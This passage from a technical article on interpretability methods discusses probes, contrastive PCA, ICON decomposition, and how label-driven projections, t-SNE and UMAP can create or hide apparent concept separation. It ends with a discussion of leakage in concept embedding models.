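
Parity also provides a simple case where a probe fails to decode the hidden feature, unlike in the examples so far. In the raw input, four numbers determine parity, and flipping any one of them flips the correct answer. Yet each number on its own is uncorrelated with parity, so a logistic regression probe on the inputs stays at chance. Even the best linear threshold classifies only 11 of the 16 patterns correctly. The network uses this information, but it takes several layers to put it into a form that a linear probe can read. A failed probe therefore shows only that one kind of rule could not decode the feature at one layer.

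The 2025 paper gives an extreme example: homomorphic encryption, a cryptographic technique for computing on data without decrypting them. Decrypting the output of each step gives the same result as carrying out that step on the original data. The system uses the hidden values at every step, but the encoding is designed to stop anyone without the key from reading them. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that neural networks encrypt anything. They note that the technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and that similar pressures may push learned networks towards simpler formats. The example refutes only the general claim that a system must hold what it uses in a readable form.

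### Looking beyond the first components

The obvious way to find a concept that is decodable but ranks low in variance is to look at more components. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, did this for 19 models that turn a piece of text into a single vector. He took pairs of opposite terms, such as "mother" and "father" for gender or "retiree" and "student" for age, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and extracted the principal directions of the differences. The method he extended uses the first direction as the concept direction by default, but he scored each direction by how well it separated the two sets of terms.

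His score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen male term falls further along the axis than a randomly chosen female one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the fourth direction separated the gender terms best, and it separated them well. The default plot of the first two directions would have left it out. The same kind of plot would have shown age in gte-large-en-v1.5, the model that did best on age, because it separated old from young along the first direction.

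Uriot treats an AUC below 0.8 as a sign that the direction has not captured the concept. Models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard for text embeddings tended to have higher AUCs (a correlation of 0.76). He used the labels to pick the best of several directions, so the threshold has to allow for high AUCs that arise by chance. If the 40 gender terms fell at random along 20 unrelated axes, the best axis would typically reach an AUC of about 0.7, with each axis scored in whichever orientation gives the higher AUC. He also found that two directions together often did much better than one, so searching for a single best axis may be too narrow.

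Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, offer a way to change the ranking instead of searching down it. The analyst supplies a second dataset, the background, that contains the unwanted variation but not the structure of interest. If *C*_X is the covariance matrix of the data under study and *C*_Y that of the background, the method takes the leading eigenvectors of

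*C*_X − α*C*_Y

where α is a weight of zero or more. These are the directions with much variance in the data and little in the background. In the paper's main demonstration, the data are 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones pasted onto photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA finds the variation in the grass, and the two digits overlap in the plot. With other photographs of grass as the background and α = 2, the zeros and ones form two clusters. The background needn't match exactly, as pictures of bicycles or sky gave similar results.

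The running example, in which truth ranks third in variance behind length and topic, shows what α does. For the background, take statements that are all true but vary equally in length and topic, so that their variance along the truth axis is only the scatter of 0.25. Suppose also that there are two quiet axes, on which the data have a variance of 0.5 and the background only 0.01. Each entry below is the variance in the data minus α times the variance in the background:

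| α | Truth | Length | Topic | Each quiet axis | Axes in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 9 | 6.25 | 0.50 | length, topic |
| 0.4 | 4.15 | 5.40 | 3.75 | 0.50 | length, truth |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | truth, one quiet axis |
| 20 | −0.75 | −171 | −119 | 0.30 | both quiet axes |

With α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA. Truth appears in the plot once α passes one third and becomes the first axis at about 0.54. If α is very large, the method selects only directions in which the background hardly varies, however little the data vary there, and truth disappears from the plot again. An embedding space with thousands of dimensions may have many such directions.

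The mathematics does not determine the right α. Abid and colleagues prove that the leading directions for different values of α are exactly those that cannot be improved on, meaning that no other direction has more variance in the data without also having more in the background, or less in the background without also having less in the data. This excludes worse trade-offs but does not rank the rest. Their software tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, groups those that give similar planes, and shows the analyst a representative plot from each of a few groups. The analyst then decides which plot to believe. If they choose the one where the known labels separate best, the labels have influenced the choice of axes, even though the algorithm never received them.

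Choosing the background also takes knowledge. In the truth example, the analyst has to know that the background statements are all true. If the background had the same mixture of true and false statements as the data, subtracting it would remove the variation in truth along with the variation in length and topic. So the method helps an analyst who already knows which variation to remove more than one who is trying to find out why an unfamiliar dataset, such as the open-domain claims discussed later, shows no split.

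### Why a successful probe does not establish use

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In the two-feature experiment, a linear probe recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. Random weights scramble the inputs but don't erase them, and the easy input was copied across four positions, so much of its information remained in that layer.

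Trained networks carry unused information for the same reason, and correlations in the test data can also make a network appear to represent something it has no access to. Suppose a network's activations depend on a patient's sex, which explains 40% of the variance along some direction. If income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex in the test data, income will appear to explain 0.6² × 40%, or about 14%, of the variance along that direction, even though the network has no access to income. A probe for income will then do better than chance, and changing the mix of patients will change its score even if the network stays the same.

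*ICON decomposition*, a paper from August 2026, proposes auditing all the candidate concepts together. The method needs at least a few hundred inputs, each labelled with a value for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. It first finds the weighted mixture of concepts and the direction in activation space whose scores have the largest covariance. It then removes what this pair accounts for and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1%. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by weight and adds them to a regression one at a time, crediting each only with the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. In the example above, sex goes first and receives the full 40%, and income receives nothing. The method reports whatever no concept explains as a separate share.

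Giving shared variance to the concept with the largest weight is a convention, as the paper acknowledges, because correlated data cannot show which concept the variance belongs to. The convention suppresses false alarms, but it can also understate the contribution of a weaker concept that the network uses.

The researchers tested ICON on simulated brain images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance by intervening on the process that generated the images. They measured error on a scale from 0 for exact agreement to 1 for none. At the last two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. This is a clear improvement, but an error of 0.34 still means that about a third of the importance was misassigned. At the output, an ordinary multiple-regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). When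 the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance that ICON assigned to them hardly changed.

A skin-cancer experiment gives the clearest example of a concept that can be decoded from a classifier but that the classifier does not use. The researchers pasted an artificial microscope-lens artefact into photographs and tested a classifier trained on images without it. The early layers encoded the artefact because it was in the pictures, but it faded before the output. As the researchers added the artefact to more of the melanoma test images, the probe's score for it in the last layers rose to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts, while ICON's stayed below 1%. When classifiers were trained on data in which the artefact did signal melanoma,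 ICON's score at the output rose with the strength of that signal, up to 43%.

Nobody knows the right answer for real brain scans, so the researchers checked ICON's output against other tests. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, while linear probes also pointed to several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's simpler explanation. For a second network, which predicted people's age, the probe scored employment status highest after age itself. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and under 1% to the other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. A statistical test for dependence on eight other concepts, with age held fixed, found that three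 were significant, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

ICON assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, and it can only assess the concepts on its list. It also measures importance as a share of variance, which raises the same problem as in the parity network. At that network's last hidden layer, ICON would presumably give the easy feature several times the importance of the hard one, although the network outputs both without error. ICON first rescales every dimension to the same variance, but this probably wouldn't remove the gap, because most single units in that network also respond mainly to the easy feature. The two features should have about equal importance at the output, so the paper's advice to follow each concept through several layers would help here.

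The paper also recommends confirming ICON's results with targeted tests. The most direct test is to intervene on the activations, which did show that the network uses parity. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on using PCA, regression or clustering, and so tend to test the features with the most variance. A strong intervention on one such feature can also mask the contribution of others, so that this feature appears to be the only one driving the output. In the parity network, someone who chose which features to test from the plot would have confirmed that the network uses the easy feature and had no reason to look for another.

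## Separation produced by the method

A PCA plot can hide a concept that a network represents well. A plot can also show two clean groups when the labels are meaningless. This happens most easily when a researcher has used the labels to choose the axes. Some projection methods turn very small differences in distance into wide gaps.

### Separating random labels

Suppose we draw 100 random points in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with independent noise of variance 1 in every dimension. We label 50 of them, chosen at random, "true" and the rest "false", so the labels are unrelated to the positions. We then compute the difference between the two groups' means and plot the points along it.

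In each dimension, the average of 50 points has variance 1/50, so the difference between the two averages has variance 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Over 4,096 dimensions, the squared length of that difference is about 4,096 × 0.04 = 163.84, so the averages are about 12.8 apart. Along the direction of that difference, the points in each group scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1, so the plot shows two clusters about 12.8 standard deviations apart.

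The gap arises because every plotted point was used to compute the direction. A point has a squared length of about 4,096 and supplies one fiftieth of its group's average, so it contributes 4,096/50 ≈ 82 to its own dot product with the difference of means. Dividing by the length of that difference, 12.8, gives 6.4, which is half the gap. The other 99 points add nothing on average. A new point was not included in the averages, so its expected position does not depend on its label, and the expected gap between two groups of new points is zero.

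For *n* points per class in *d* dimensions, the spurious gap is roughly √(2*d*/*n*) standard deviations. Even with 5,000 points per class, the gap is 1.3. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which reduces *d* to an effective dimension of about (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If the effective dimension were only 100, the gap with 50 points per class would still be about 2.

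A real difference between the classes can be hard to tell from this. Suppose that the same noise surrounds two classes whose true averages lie 6 standard deviations apart:

| Labels | Gap on the fitted points | Same, after shuffling the labels | Gap on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Real shift of 6 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 2.5 |

The two plots look nearly the same on the fitted points but differ on the new points, which the fitted direction separates poorly. A threshold along it misclassifies about 10% of new points, whereas one along the true direction would misclassify about 0.1%.

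Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, plotted LLaMA-2 activations projected onto the difference of means for datasets covering 36 behaviours. They rescaled each plot so that the group averages sat at 1 and −1. The averages are therefore equally far apart in every plot, and would be even with random labels, so the viewer has to look at the scatter around them. Difference-of-means vectors fitted to 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random samples, while those fitted to 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. Random labels would not produce such agreement, because two samples of 500 from a set of 1,000 share about half their examples, and that overlap alone would give a similarity of only about 0.5.

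### PCA, and choosing the best of many plots

PCA fitted to the same 100 points avoids this error because shuffling the labels does not change its axes. The shuffled labels split the points into two random halves, whose averages typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations along any one component, so the plot shows one cloud with the colours mixed.

PCA overfits the variance of the points it is fitted to. If 100 points are drawn from a distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, random matrix theory predicts a variance of about (1 + √40.96)² ≈ 55 along the first component. New points from the same distribution, projected onto that component, would have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 7.4 for the original points.

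The labels again have some influence on the result when a researcher looks at many plots and shows the one that separates best. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the researcher checks the first two components at each, for a total of 64 axes. With random labels and 50 points per class, the largest of 64 independent gaps is about 0.5 standard deviations. Checking 20 components per layer raises it to about 0.7. That is far less than the 12.8 produced by setting 4,096 weights, because choosing among 640 fixed axes gives much less freedom. But with 10 points per class the figures become 1.2 and 1.5, and a gap of 1.5 looks like a modest, believable concept. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true number of independent axes is smaller. The same arithmetic applies to someone who tries several hundred concepts at one layer and publishes the clearest.

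Researchers can search for a layer and component that show separation as long as they confirm it on other data, for example by choosing the layer and component on half of the examples and plotting the other half. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often use projections both to find patterns and to confirm them, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

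### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points

The white-wings plot was made with t-SNE. Like the related method UMAP, t-SNE has no fixed axes and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. We call the output of either method a map.

The account of t-SNE by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, begins by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. For each activation *a*ᵢ, the algorithm gives every other activation *a*ⱼ the probability

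*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*a*ᵢ − *a*ₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except *i*. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The algorithm adjusts it until the probabilities are spread over the same effective number of neighbours for every point. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. A point in a crowded region gets a small width and a point in a sparse region a large one, which removes most of the information about density before the layout starts.

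The algorithm then averages the two directions, *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*))/2*n*, where *n* is now the total number of points. For the positions *y*ᵢ on the page it computes a matching set of probabilities,

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs, and moves the points in small steps to reduce

Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ)

Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a large term to the sum, because *p*ᵢⱼ is large and *q*ᵢⱼ is small. A pair with *p*ᵢⱼ near zero adds almost nothing. Such pairs drift apart because the *q*ᵢⱼ must add up to 1, but the formula hardly constrains how far. Many arrangements cannot be improved by any small step, so the starting positions affect the result.

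UMAP joins each point to its *k* nearest neighbours to form a graph, then optimises a layout so that its own graph matches the first, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*). An edge's weight falls with distance beyond the point's nearest neighbour, so even an isolated point has one strong connection. The layout step pulls joined points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The main settings are *k* and the minimum distance between points in the layout, which controls how tightly clusters pack.

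Neither method in its standard form uses the labels, so arbitrary labels appear mixed in the plot, as they do with PCA. The clusters are less trustworthy, because points have nearest neighbours even in pure noise, and t-SNE with a very low perplexity gathers neighbouring points into small clumps.

### What distances, sizes and gaps mean

Adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE map. In the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*), the constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

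Suppose two groups of points have squared distances of 2 within each group and 10 between them. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,002 and 1,010. Real points can have these distances, for example if each point gets its own extra dimension. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group, from 0 for no difference up to 1, falls from 0.55 to 0.004. Yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both datasets.

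Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, at every perplexity. They built such an impostor dataset for a dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original map. All pairs of points keep the same order by distance in the impostor, so its clusters are weak rather than invented. Earlier theorems guarantee that sufficiently well-separated round clusters will appear as clusters. When two colours are separated in a t-SNE map, a reader can usually conclude that the label is related to which points are neighbours, but not that the difference is large.

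The problem is worse when all distances are nearly equal, which is common in high-dimensional data. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at exactly equal distances, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained strikingly different maps. Data like these can yield any map that t-SNE can produce. In another test, they drew points from two high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE displayed correctly, but the clusters disappeared from the map when they added one point at the average of all the others. In high dimensions, a point at the average is closer to each of the others than they are to one another, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point. The researchers also prove that a t-SNE map can't place one point far from all the rest, and in practice extreme outliers often landed inside a cluster.

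The gaps between classes in a t-SNE map depend on the perplexity setting as well as the data. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, made t-SNE maps of 94 labelled datasets at eleven perplexities from 1 to 1,024. They compared how separated each pair of classes was in the original space and in the map. The maps exaggerated the separation between classes at intermediate perplexities and understated it at low and high ones. In a collection of clothing photographs, trousers and dresses are close together in the original space, but a wide gap appears between them in the maps at intermediate perplexities. Pullovers, coats and shirts overlap in the original space and overlapped in every map. Overlap between classes in a t-SNE map is therefore better evidence of overlap in the original space than a gap is of distance there.

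The usual ways of scoring a map would miss the exaggeration. Jeon and colleagues kept one UMAP map fixed and scrambled the original data in steps until none of its structure remained. Scores that measured class separation in the map alone did not change, because they never use the original data. Michaël Aupetit pointed out the problem with such scores in 2014, in *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques*. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes a new mapping method, still uses one. It reports that 92.2% of a point's nearest neighbours in its map of handwritten digits share the point's label, against 91.1% for UMAP, and justifies the score on the grounds that the evaluation datasets have well-defined classes. That may be reasonable for digits, but not for a concept plot, where we want to find out whether the classes differ at all.

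The review by Jeon and colleagues of 136 papers on visual analysis shows how common the misreadings are. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. The reviewers concluded from earlier benchmarks and user studies that the two methods suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. For comparing distances, densities or the separation of labelled classes, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce the original distances. Many papers still used t-SNE and UMAP for these comparisons, even after Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson warned in a widely read 2016 article, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, that distances between clusters may mean nothing and depend heavily on the settings.

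The reviewers consider t-SNE and UMAP unsuitable for checking whether points coloured by a known label separate. Their verdict is coarse, because it rates methods without regard to settings, which almost none of the papers reported. It also needs qualifying here, because PCA, which doesn't exaggerate gaps in this way, can leave the concept out altogether.

### Many equally good maps

Even with the data and the method fixed, there is usually no single best map. *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies all the maps that are about equally good, those whose loss (the quantity the layout minimises) is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest found. Across these maps, whole clusters can move, rotate or stretch while keeping their internal neighbourhoods. The left-to-right order of clusters may therefore reflect only the random seed.

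The researchers use this freedom to make the axes easier to read. Their first method adds a penalty for pairs of points that aren't neighbours:

(1 − cos θᵢⱼ)²

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the line from *i* to *j* in the map and the same line in the PCA plot. Leaving out neighbouring pairs lets the global layout align more closely with the principal components without disturbing the neighbourhoods. For each of five mapping methods and each task, they made 235 maps, using 47 penalty strengths and five random seeds, and kept those with a comparable loss. They measured agreement with PCA by how often the map and the PCA plot ranked the distances between class centres in the same order. Across ten datasets and five methods, agreement fell in only 5 of 50 cases. Most gains were small, such as an increase from 0.74 to 0.76 for one method on handwritten digits, but with another method, agreement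 rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on a three-dimensional model of an aeroplane.

The second method aligns the horizontal axis with a concept, using labels. It penalises the squared difference between how far apart two points are horizontally and how far apart their concept labels are, after standardising both:

((*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ) − (*l*ᵢ − *l*ⱼ))²

where *y* is now the horizontal position and *l* the label. In the clothing photographs, the researchers ordered the classes from feet to head, and the map then ran from footwear on the left to tops on the right. Its quality scores barely changed, although the algorithm had only 10% of the labels.

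The order along the axis of such a map is no evidence that a network represents the concept in that order, because the labels put it there. The scores hardly changed, which shows how little the neighbourhoods determine the layout. Sun and colleagues note that forcing a concept onto data that contradict it will raise the loss, but they leave a formal test for later. A rough test would be to repeat the alignment with shuffled labels and compare the loss.

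Their third method identifies what the good maps have in common. It takes pairs that are neighbours in the original space, scores each by its distance in the maps plus a penalty if that distance varies between maps, and redraws the map from the best-scoring pairs. As few as five maps are enough. For handwritten digits, this removed links between different digits with similar pixels, such as a 5 and a 3, and made the digit clusters cleaner. Cleaner clusters are desirable for digits, but judging the map by them again relies partly on class labels.

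Maps that agree across runs can also mislead. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports datasets where clusters and outliers change from run to run, and others where the maps are extremely stable but overfit noise. The paper also describes criticism of a project to sequence a million American genomes, which published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot's well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method, but it included no indication of this.

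### Controls

Five checks cover most of these errors, and each has a blind spot:

| Control | Error it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot held-out points | A direction fitted to chance differences between the labelled groups | A feature that correlates with the concept in the held-out data too |
| Repeat everything with shuffled labels | Separation that the fitting or the search would produce with any labels | The same correlated feature |
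| Repeat with other seeds and settings | Clusters and gaps peculiar to one run | Distortions that every run shares |
| State the explained variance | Treating two axes as the whole representation | A concept with little variance that the model uses |
| Score the separation in the full space | Gaps that a map exaggerates, and concepts that a plot hides | Overfitting, if the score uses the fitted points |

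Holding out points requires care when examples are related. If photographs of one species appear on both sides of the split, a direction that only recognises the species will pass the held-out test. Holding out points is also harder with t-SNE, which arranges a fixed set of points and has no rule for placing a new one. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) attribute some of the misuse of these maps to this limitation and supply a rule, LOO-map, based on adding one point at a time. The mapping methods that Sun and colleagues used avoid the problem by training a network that can compute positions for new points.

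A shuffled-label test has to repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer, component and perplexity. If the real gap is larger than the gaps from all 99 shuffles, random labels would produce a gap that large at most about one time in 100. The shuffling also has to keep together examples that were labeled as a group. In the bird data, all photographs of a species share their concept labels, so the researcher should shuffle labels between whole species. If the labels were shuffled between single photographs, almost any concept would show a larger gap than its shuffled versions, simply because the network groups birds by species.

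Explained variance is easy to report for PCA. In the example of 100 random points, the first two components explain less than 3% of the variance, which should make the viewer cautious. t-SNE and UMAP have no equivalent statistic, so the separation score in the full space is more important for them.

The choice of that score matters in high dimensions. A simple score counts the points that lie closer to their own class's average than to the other's. It gives a perfect result on the random points with arbitrary labels because each point pulls its own class's average towards itself, which is also why the difference of means separated them. The silhouette score avoids this problem because it compares pairs of points and leaves out a point's distance to itself. But noise in thousands of dimensions makes all distances nearly equal, so the silhouette score is tiny even when the classes are well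 separated. With unit noise in 4,096 dimensions, two classes whose true averages lie 12.8 standard deviations apart get a silhouette of only about 0.01, although a threshold along the right direction would classify almost every point correctly. The accuracy of a linear probe on held-out points avoids both problems, provided there are enough examples to fit the probe.

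## Plots of concept embedding models coloured by concept and by task

A concept embedding model passes the plotted vectors directly to the layer that predicts the species, so anything they contain besides the concept can affect the prediction. Plots of these vectors tend to show small clusters inside larger ones. The model's designers interpreted the small clusters as a sign of rich concept representations, but other researchers who saw the same kind of clusters concluded that the vectors contain information about the species beyond what the concepts provide.

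### From one number per concept to a vector

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept encoder predicts the concepts and a label predictor, often a single linear layer, computes the answer from them. In a "hard" CBM, the two parts train separately and the model rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. A "soft" CBM trains both parts together and passes on probabilities such as 0.83.

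This design loses accuracy when the listed concepts do not determine the answer, or when the label predictor is too simple to combine them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed the second problem with a task called XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is true. Their CBMs with a linear label predictor got 51% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. A hybrid model, which adds numbers trained without concept labels, reached 99%. But correcting the hybrid model's concepts in the bird data barely changed its accuracy.

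In a concept embedding model (CEM), the extra numbers belong to particular concepts. For each concept, two small layers compute the "present" vector *c*⁺ and the "absent" vector *c*⁻ from a shared list of numbers *h*. The model mixes the two vectors according to the predicted probability *p* and joins the mixtures for all the concepts into one list. A linear label predictor then computes the answer from that list.

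Take a made-up case with two numbers per vector. A gull and a tern, both white-winged, produce these vectors for "white wings":

| Photograph | *c*⁺ | *c*⁻ | *p* | Mixture *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | (2.0, 0.6) | (−1.0, 0.2) | 0.9 | (1.70, 0.56) |
| Tern | (2.0, −0.6) | (−1.0, −0.2) | 0.9 | (1.70, −0.56) |

For the gull, the first coordinate of the mixture is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 1.70, and the second is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. Both photographs have the same *p*, so a soft CBM would pass the same number to its label predictor for both. The CEM's label predictor also receives the second coordinate, which distinguishes the gull from the tern.

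The training loss permits this:

loss = task loss + α × concept loss

The concept loss compares *p* with the concept label and doesn't use the mixture. Any difference between vectors that helps to identify the species lowers the task loss. The weight α, which was 5 for the bird data, sets how much the concept labels count.

If the model had given the gull *p* = 0.1, its mixture would be (−0.70, 0.24), and a person who corrected the concept by setting *p* to 1 would move the mixture to (2.0, 0.6). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random interventions to training, which they call RandInt, to make the label predictor respond to such corrections. For each concept, with probability 0.25, training uses the true concept label in place of *p*. The task loss then updates only the vector for the true state. Higher probabilities lowered accuracy slightly and made corrections more effective, but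 the benefit levelled off at about 0.25.

### The 2022 evidence for meaningful embeddings

Each of the two main clusters in the white-wings plot contains smaller ones. To identify these, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took five random test photographs and looked up the five nearest neighbours of each in the white-wings embedding. The neighbours tended to be birds of the same species. This check used distances in the full embedding space, so t-SNE's tendency to exaggerate gaps cannot explain the grouping by species. The researchers concluded that the embedding forms a hierarchy, first by whether the concept is present and then by task label, and that it therefore captures meaningful semantics beyond the concept label.

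They also proposed a measure of how well embeddings match their labels, the concept alignment score (CAS). For one concept, the procedure sorts the test inputs into ρ clusters by their embeddings and computes the homogeneity

*h* = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)

where H(label) is the entropy of the concept label, meaning our uncertainty about it in bits, and H(label | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the cluster. Suppose that half of the birds have white wings. If one cluster contains all the white-winged birds and the other contains the rest, *h* is 1. If each cluster is a 75–25 mixture, knowing the cluster still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty and *h* is only 0.19. The CAS is the average of *h* over all concepts and over many values of ρ, from two clusters up to as many clusters as there are inputs.

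The scale does not start at zero. With one cluster per input, every cluster is homogeneous and *h* is 1 whatever the embeddings look like. With two inputs per cluster, half of the pairs would match by chance for a balanced concept, which gives an *h* of about 0.5. Averaging over all values of ρ, I get roughly 50 out of 100 for an embedding that has nothing to do with its concept. The published scores should be read against that floor:

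| Model | Birds (CUB) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, no concept labels | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| CBM passing on rounded concepts | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| CBM passing on probabilities | 80.8 | 75.6 |
| Hybrid | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| CEM | 86.1 | 79.5 |

The CEM has the highest CAS on both datasets, but on the birds, a network that never saw a concept label scored higher than both CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because many bird concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. With majority-voted labels, this effect is as strong as it can be, since a cluster containing one species is homogeneous for every concept. The species subclusters in the white-wings plot therefore raise the CAS, and we cannot infer from a high score on this dataset whether the embedding represents wings or species. The face data are a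 better test because the researchers built those classes so that the concepts are balanced across them. The network without concept labels scored lowest on that dataset.

Another experiment tested whether the extra information helps predict concepts the model was never taught. The researchers trained a CEM and a hybrid model on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then fitted linear probes to each model's whole bottleneck (all the numbers the label predictor takes as input) to predict the other 84. Over five training runs, the probes got 94.33% of the labels right for the CEM and 91.83% for the hybrid model, so the CEM's probes made about 30% fewer errors.

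Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this result to suggest that the CEM's bottleneck is considerably more interpretable. The two models classified species about equally well (76.8% for the CEM and 77.2% for the hybrid), so better species recognition doesn't explain the gap. However, the species determines all 84 labels, so a bottleneck that encodes species in a form that a linear probe can easily read would do well even without representing any of the 84 attributes as something visible in the picture. Koh and colleagues' probes got about 91% of the concept labels right from an ordinary species classifier, although the network and the set of concepts were different.

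### The same kind of embedding, coloured by task

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats the extra information as a defect. It gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The model's concepts include tumour grade, which a pathologist can see in the tissue, but not whether the cancer has spread, which also affects the right treatment. During training, the model can store hints about the spread in its number for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation will change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

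They distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. For CBMs, they measure task leakage by comparing the model's number for a concept, *ĉ*, with the true concept label *t*:

task leakage = [I(*ĉ*, *y*) − I(*t*, *y*)] / H(*y*), or zero if this is negative

Here *y* is the task label, and I(*a*, *b*) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. A corresponding score for pairs of concepts measures leakage between them.

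The subtraction is needed because any relevant concept carries some information about the answer. One of their synthetic datasets, TabularToy, has three yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes when at least two are true. If the concepts were independent, the answer would be yes for 75% of inputs with concept 1 and for 25% of those without it. Knowing concept 1 would then remove 0.19 bits from an initial uncertainty of one bit. A representation of concept 1 that revealed the answer completely would remove the whole bit, so its task leakage would be 0.81.

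Accuracy does not reveal this kind of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. Both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points because its label predictor relied on small differences in the predicted probabilities, which are absent from the true labels. Across eight versions of the dataset, the task leakage score correlated with this loss of accuracy at 0.49 to 0.84. The score was close to zero for hard CBMs, as it should be.

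*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) also found no strong correlation between concept accuracy and concept quality in CBMs that take their concept labels from models trained on images and text. Its leakage score starts with the concepts least correlated with the task. If the model's versions of these concepts predict the answer better than the true concept labels do, they must contain other information.

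For CEMs, Parisini and colleagues plotted the mixture for the first concept on its first two principal components. When they coloured the points by task label, clear clusters appeared, whether or not training had included random interventions. The colours also clustered when they coloured the same points by the second and third concepts. In TabularToy, these concepts explained the fine structure that the task label did not. PCA does not use the labels or stretch gaps as t-SNE does, so these clusters are not artefacts of the projection.

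Some difference in colour would appear even without leakage. If the embedding of concept 1 in TabularToy encoded only concept 1, the plot would show two clusters, one with 75% "yes" answers and the other with 25%. A viewer who looked only at the colouring by task might call that a partial separation by task. Leakage appears as a further split by answer among inputs with the same value of concept 1, which a viewer can see only by using the concept and task labels together.

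To measure the leakage, Parisini and colleagues had to change their scores. Estimates of mutual information have biases that depend on the number of dimensions, so they could not subtract a figure for a single label from one for a 16-number vector. They dropped the subtraction and used three averages:

task score = average of I(*c*ᵢ, *y*) / H(*y*) over all concepts *i*

other-concept score = average of I(*c*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) / H(*t*ⱼ) over pairs of different concepts

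own-concept score = average of I(*c*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) / H(*t*ᵢ) over all concepts *i*

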